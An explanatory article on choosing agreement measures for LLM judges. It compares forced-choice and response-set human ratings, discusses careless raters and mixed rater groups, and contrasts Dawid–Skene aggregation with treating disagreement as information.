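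| | Picks yes when forced | Accepts yes | Accepts no | KL, forced choice | Squared error, response sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | | |
| Like-minded judge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0 |
| One-answer judge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |

The like-minded judge does worse than the one-answer judge on all three measures when both are scored against the forced-choice ratings. Its most probable rating is yes, but most raters picked no, and its confidence is 0.8 when agreement is only 0.4. The one-answer judge gets perfect scores for KL divergence and calibration error, even though its ratings don't reflect that most people could accept calling the comment toxic.

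The last column is the sum of the squared differences between the judge's acceptance shares and people's. KL divergence can't compare the two sets as a whole, because the shares in each don't sum to one. But each rating is now its own yes/no question (is this rating reasonable?), so an evaluator can still compute accuracy, calibration error and KL divergence for each rating separately.

### Which measures picked good judges

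Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. The tasks covered toxic comments, the three parts of ChaosNLI, four criteria from SummEval, the factual accuracy of summaries and two qualities of chatbot replies. Each judge rated 200 items per task, ten times with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a response-set prompt.

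The judges' answers to the two prompts gave an estimate of β for each judge and task. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. The judges therefore differed widely in how they resolved the same kind of doubt, and they can't all have resolved it as people do.

The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They assumed a value of β for people, computed how many would accept each rating, and repeated the analysis over the range of values they had found in the judges. For each value, they picked the judge with the best score on an agreement measure and checked how much worse it did in use than the best available judge. One use was content filtering, scored by decision consistency (whether the judge and people made the same decision at a given threshold). The other was estimating prevalence, scored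 by the difference between the share of items the judge put above the threshold and the share people did.

Judges chosen by measures based on the most frequent rating, such as agreement with the majority and Cohen's kappa, were worse even when β was small. The best forced-choice measures compare whole distributions. Judges chosen by human-to-judge KL divergence were nearly as good as those chosen by response-set squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, but fell behind at higher values. In the worst cases, judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

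The damage varied by task. On SNLI, the judge with the best kappa also had the smallest error in estimated prevalence. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best judge-to-human KL divergence, but using it instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. β was set to zero for people, so the recorded human ratings were exactly right and the whole error came from how the judges broke ties.

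Response-set squared error had an advantage because the test scored both uses by applying a threshold to response-set shares, the same shares that this metric compares. Its win shows that an evaluator should measure the quantity the decision depends on, but it can't show that response sets are the right quantity for every decision.

The best forced-choice measure is also less clear than the ranking suggests. The paper's main text recommends human-to-judge KL divergence when only forced choices are available, but a caption in its appendix reports that this direction did poorly and that judge-to-human KL was the robust one. The notes to the study's code, posted under the first author's username, lguerdan, recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. All three sources favor comparing distributions over comparing most frequent ratings. The argument about minority ratings in the section on KL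 divergence is a firmer basis for choosing the direction of KL than these experiments are.

Simulations with 50 invented judges help explain the results. Every agreement measure picked about equally good judges when people and judges leaned the same way in cases of doubt, or when the task was fully specified. Measures based on the most frequent rating failed when people and judges leaned in opposite directions. Full specification also saved money, because one rating per item on a fully specified task led to choices as good as those made with three ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

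### What to ask raters

Adding a clearly defined option such as "tie" or "both are reasonable" is the easiest fix, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend it wherever the task allows. The definition matters because raters could use a vague "maybe" to mean that both answers are acceptable, that they don't know, or that they would rather move on.

If the forced choices already exist, a small pilot can estimate β. In the experiments, 100 to 200 paired ratings, in which a rater answers the same item once as a forced choice and once as a response set, were enough to choose judges almost as well as full response sets did. Suppose 100 raters do this for comments like the one above. About 60 pick no, and the estimate of β from those 60 has a standard error of 0.06, so the estimated share who accept yes has a standard error of about 0.04. But the method uses one β for the whole task, and the simulated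 people also had one β per task, so the experiments don't test how well it works when raters are torn over some items and certain about others.

An evaluator who can't run a pilot can try several values of β and see whether the best judge changes. If the same judge scores best at every value tried from 0 to 0.5, the missing information probably doesn't matter for choosing a judge.

There is also a case for keeping the forced choice. Someone who accepts both ratings but picks no may lean toward no, and a response set discards that leaning. Asking which ratings "could reasonably apply" also encourages people to be generous. A platform should use forced choices if it wants to block only what most people would call toxic if pressed, but it needs response sets if it wants to block whatever most people could reasonably take as toxic. These two policies lead to opposite decisions on the example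 comment, and no agreement measure can show which policy to choose.

### Careless raters

Suppose one rater in five doesn't read the replies and answers yes or no by tossing a coin. If a share π of careful raters say yes, the recorded share is 0.8π + 0.1. On the four items of the running example, the shares of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.82, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.26. Every share moves toward one half, so hedging improves a judge's score. The table assumes unlimited raters, so none of the change comes from small panels.

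| | KL, all careful | KL, one in five careless | Calibration error, all careful | Calibration error, one in five careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Near judge | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.0675 | 0.0375 |
| Constant judge | 0.146 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Overconfident judge | 0.631 | 0.797 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The near judge now beats the matching judge on both measures, because its probabilities for items A, B and D happen to err in the same direction as the noise. Accuracy against the majority of all raters still correctly ranks the matching judge first, at 100% to the near judge's 75%, because coin tosses can't move the share of yes ratings across one half.

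Careless raters who always click yes do more harm. If they make up a fifth of the raters, an item that 40% of careful raters accept gets a recorded share of 52%, which changes the majority from no to yes. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, errors that favoured one rating had a large effect on estimates of prevalence, while errors with no preferred direction had a limited effect even when 40% of response sets were wrong.

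They also found that rater error hardly changed the ranking of judges by response-set squared error or Jensen-Shannon divergence. But their invented judges differed from people at random, independently of the raters' mistakes. A ranking can reverse when rater errors move the recorded ratings closer to the worse judge's ratings, as happens with the near judge here. Real judges may well fit this pattern, since a model trained on noisy ratings learns to reproduce the noise.

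The evaluator can estimate how many raters are careless by including check items with an obvious answer. A rater who answers by coin toss misses half of these items, so if raters miss 10% of them overall, about 20% of raters are probably careless. The evaluator can then correct for the flattening, which for item A gives (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. Excluding the raters who fail the checks is simpler and doesn't assume that careless raters choose each answer equally often. But excluding raters because they disagree with the others on contested items would also remove attentive raters with a minority view.

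### Two groups in one distribution

Even when raters are careful and the form is perfect, their pooled ratings can be a poor target if the pool mixes groups that the evaluator needs to tell apart. Suppose half the raters of a reply are nurses and half are patients, and 95% of the nurses but only 5% of the patients call it helpful. The pooled share is 50%, the same as for a reply that half of each group calls helpful. A judge that gives both replies 0.5 has a KL divergence of zero from the pooled ratings on each. Its divergence on the first reply is 0.49 nats when measured against either group alone.

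The algebra that separated calibration from grouping applies here too. If q is the judge's distribution,

average KL(group ‖ q) = KL(pool ‖ q) + average KL(group ‖ pool)

with each group weighted by its share of the pool. The second term depends only on how much the groups differ, so no single distribution can reduce it. A judge can do better only if its prompt names the group whose ratings it should predict.

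The mix of raters can also be wrong for the purpose. If nurses made up 80% of the panel but only half of the chatbot's users, the recorded share would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A judge that matched it would have a divergence of 0.17 nats from the users' distribution. Weighting each group's ratings by its share of the users corrects the target to 0.5, provided the evaluator stored each rater's group and has enough ratings from both.

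Guerdan and colleagues leave the choice of population to the evaluator, who might want all users in a region or only licensed radiologists. It is best to choose before collecting ratings, because splitting a panel of five into two groups afterwards leaves only two or three raters in each, and the small-panel bias on a yes/no item could be around 0.2 nats. Comparing the groups over many similar items is more reliable than comparing them item by item.

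### Disagreement as information or as error

Researchers have long treated disagreement as a defect to remove. The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to estimate how often doctors err when nobody knows the right answer. They assumed that each item has one true rating and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each rating, depending on the true one. Their algorithm takes the vote shares as its first estimates of the true ratings, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, and then uses those rates to update the estimates of the true ratings. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

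The result can overrule a majority. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says yes and the others say no. The odds of yes are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so the probability that yes is the true rating is 0.8, despite the two votes against it.

Barbara Plank, a researcher in language processing, argued the opposite case in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She wrote that the usual practice of minimizing disagreement assumes there is a single truth and neglects real variation from subjective judgment or from several plausible answers. On that view, merging the labels discards data, and a judge should be scored against the distribution of labels.

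The Dawid–Skene model gives badly wrong results when raters have real differences of opinion. If 60 of 100 raters say yes to an item, and each rater is right 60% of the time, the odds of yes are 1.5 to the power 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. The result is near certainty about an item that 40% of raters reject, and training or scoring a judge against it would reward overconfidence. The model would also assign low reliability to a rater who consistently holds a minority view, and so give that rater's answers little weight.

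The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between raters as opinion. Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a summary gives a date that the article contradicts. If 30% of raters miss the contradiction, a judge that gives "consistent" a probability of 0.3 is reproducing their error. Dawid and Skene's model suits such criteria, as long as raters err independently and each has rated enough items for their error rate to be estimated. It can't correct an error that all raters make for the same reason, so checking the source is better still. For helpfulness, offensiveness or style, the distribution of ratings is usually the right target. One dataset can contain both kinds of question, so the target should be chosen separately for each criterion.

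The two positions conflict less once an evaluator separates rater error from the views that careful raters hold. Dawid and Skene wanted to remove error, while Plank wants to keep the differences between careful raters' views. An evaluator can't separate the two using forced-choice ratings collected once, but asking the same people again some weeks later helps. Suppose 60% of raters say yes to an item in each round. If everyone has a settled view, every rater gives the same answer twice. If everyone answers at random with a 60% chance of yes, only 52% do. If one rater in five tosses a coin and the rest have settled views, 90% do.

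A careful rater who accepts both answers may also choose differently the second time, so the repeat should ask for response sets, meaning all the answers each rater accepts. Matching answers don't prove that a rater holds an opinion either, because someone who misread the instructions may misread them the same way twice. Asking a few raters in the minority to explain their answers can reveal such misreadings, and it costs less than another round of ratings.
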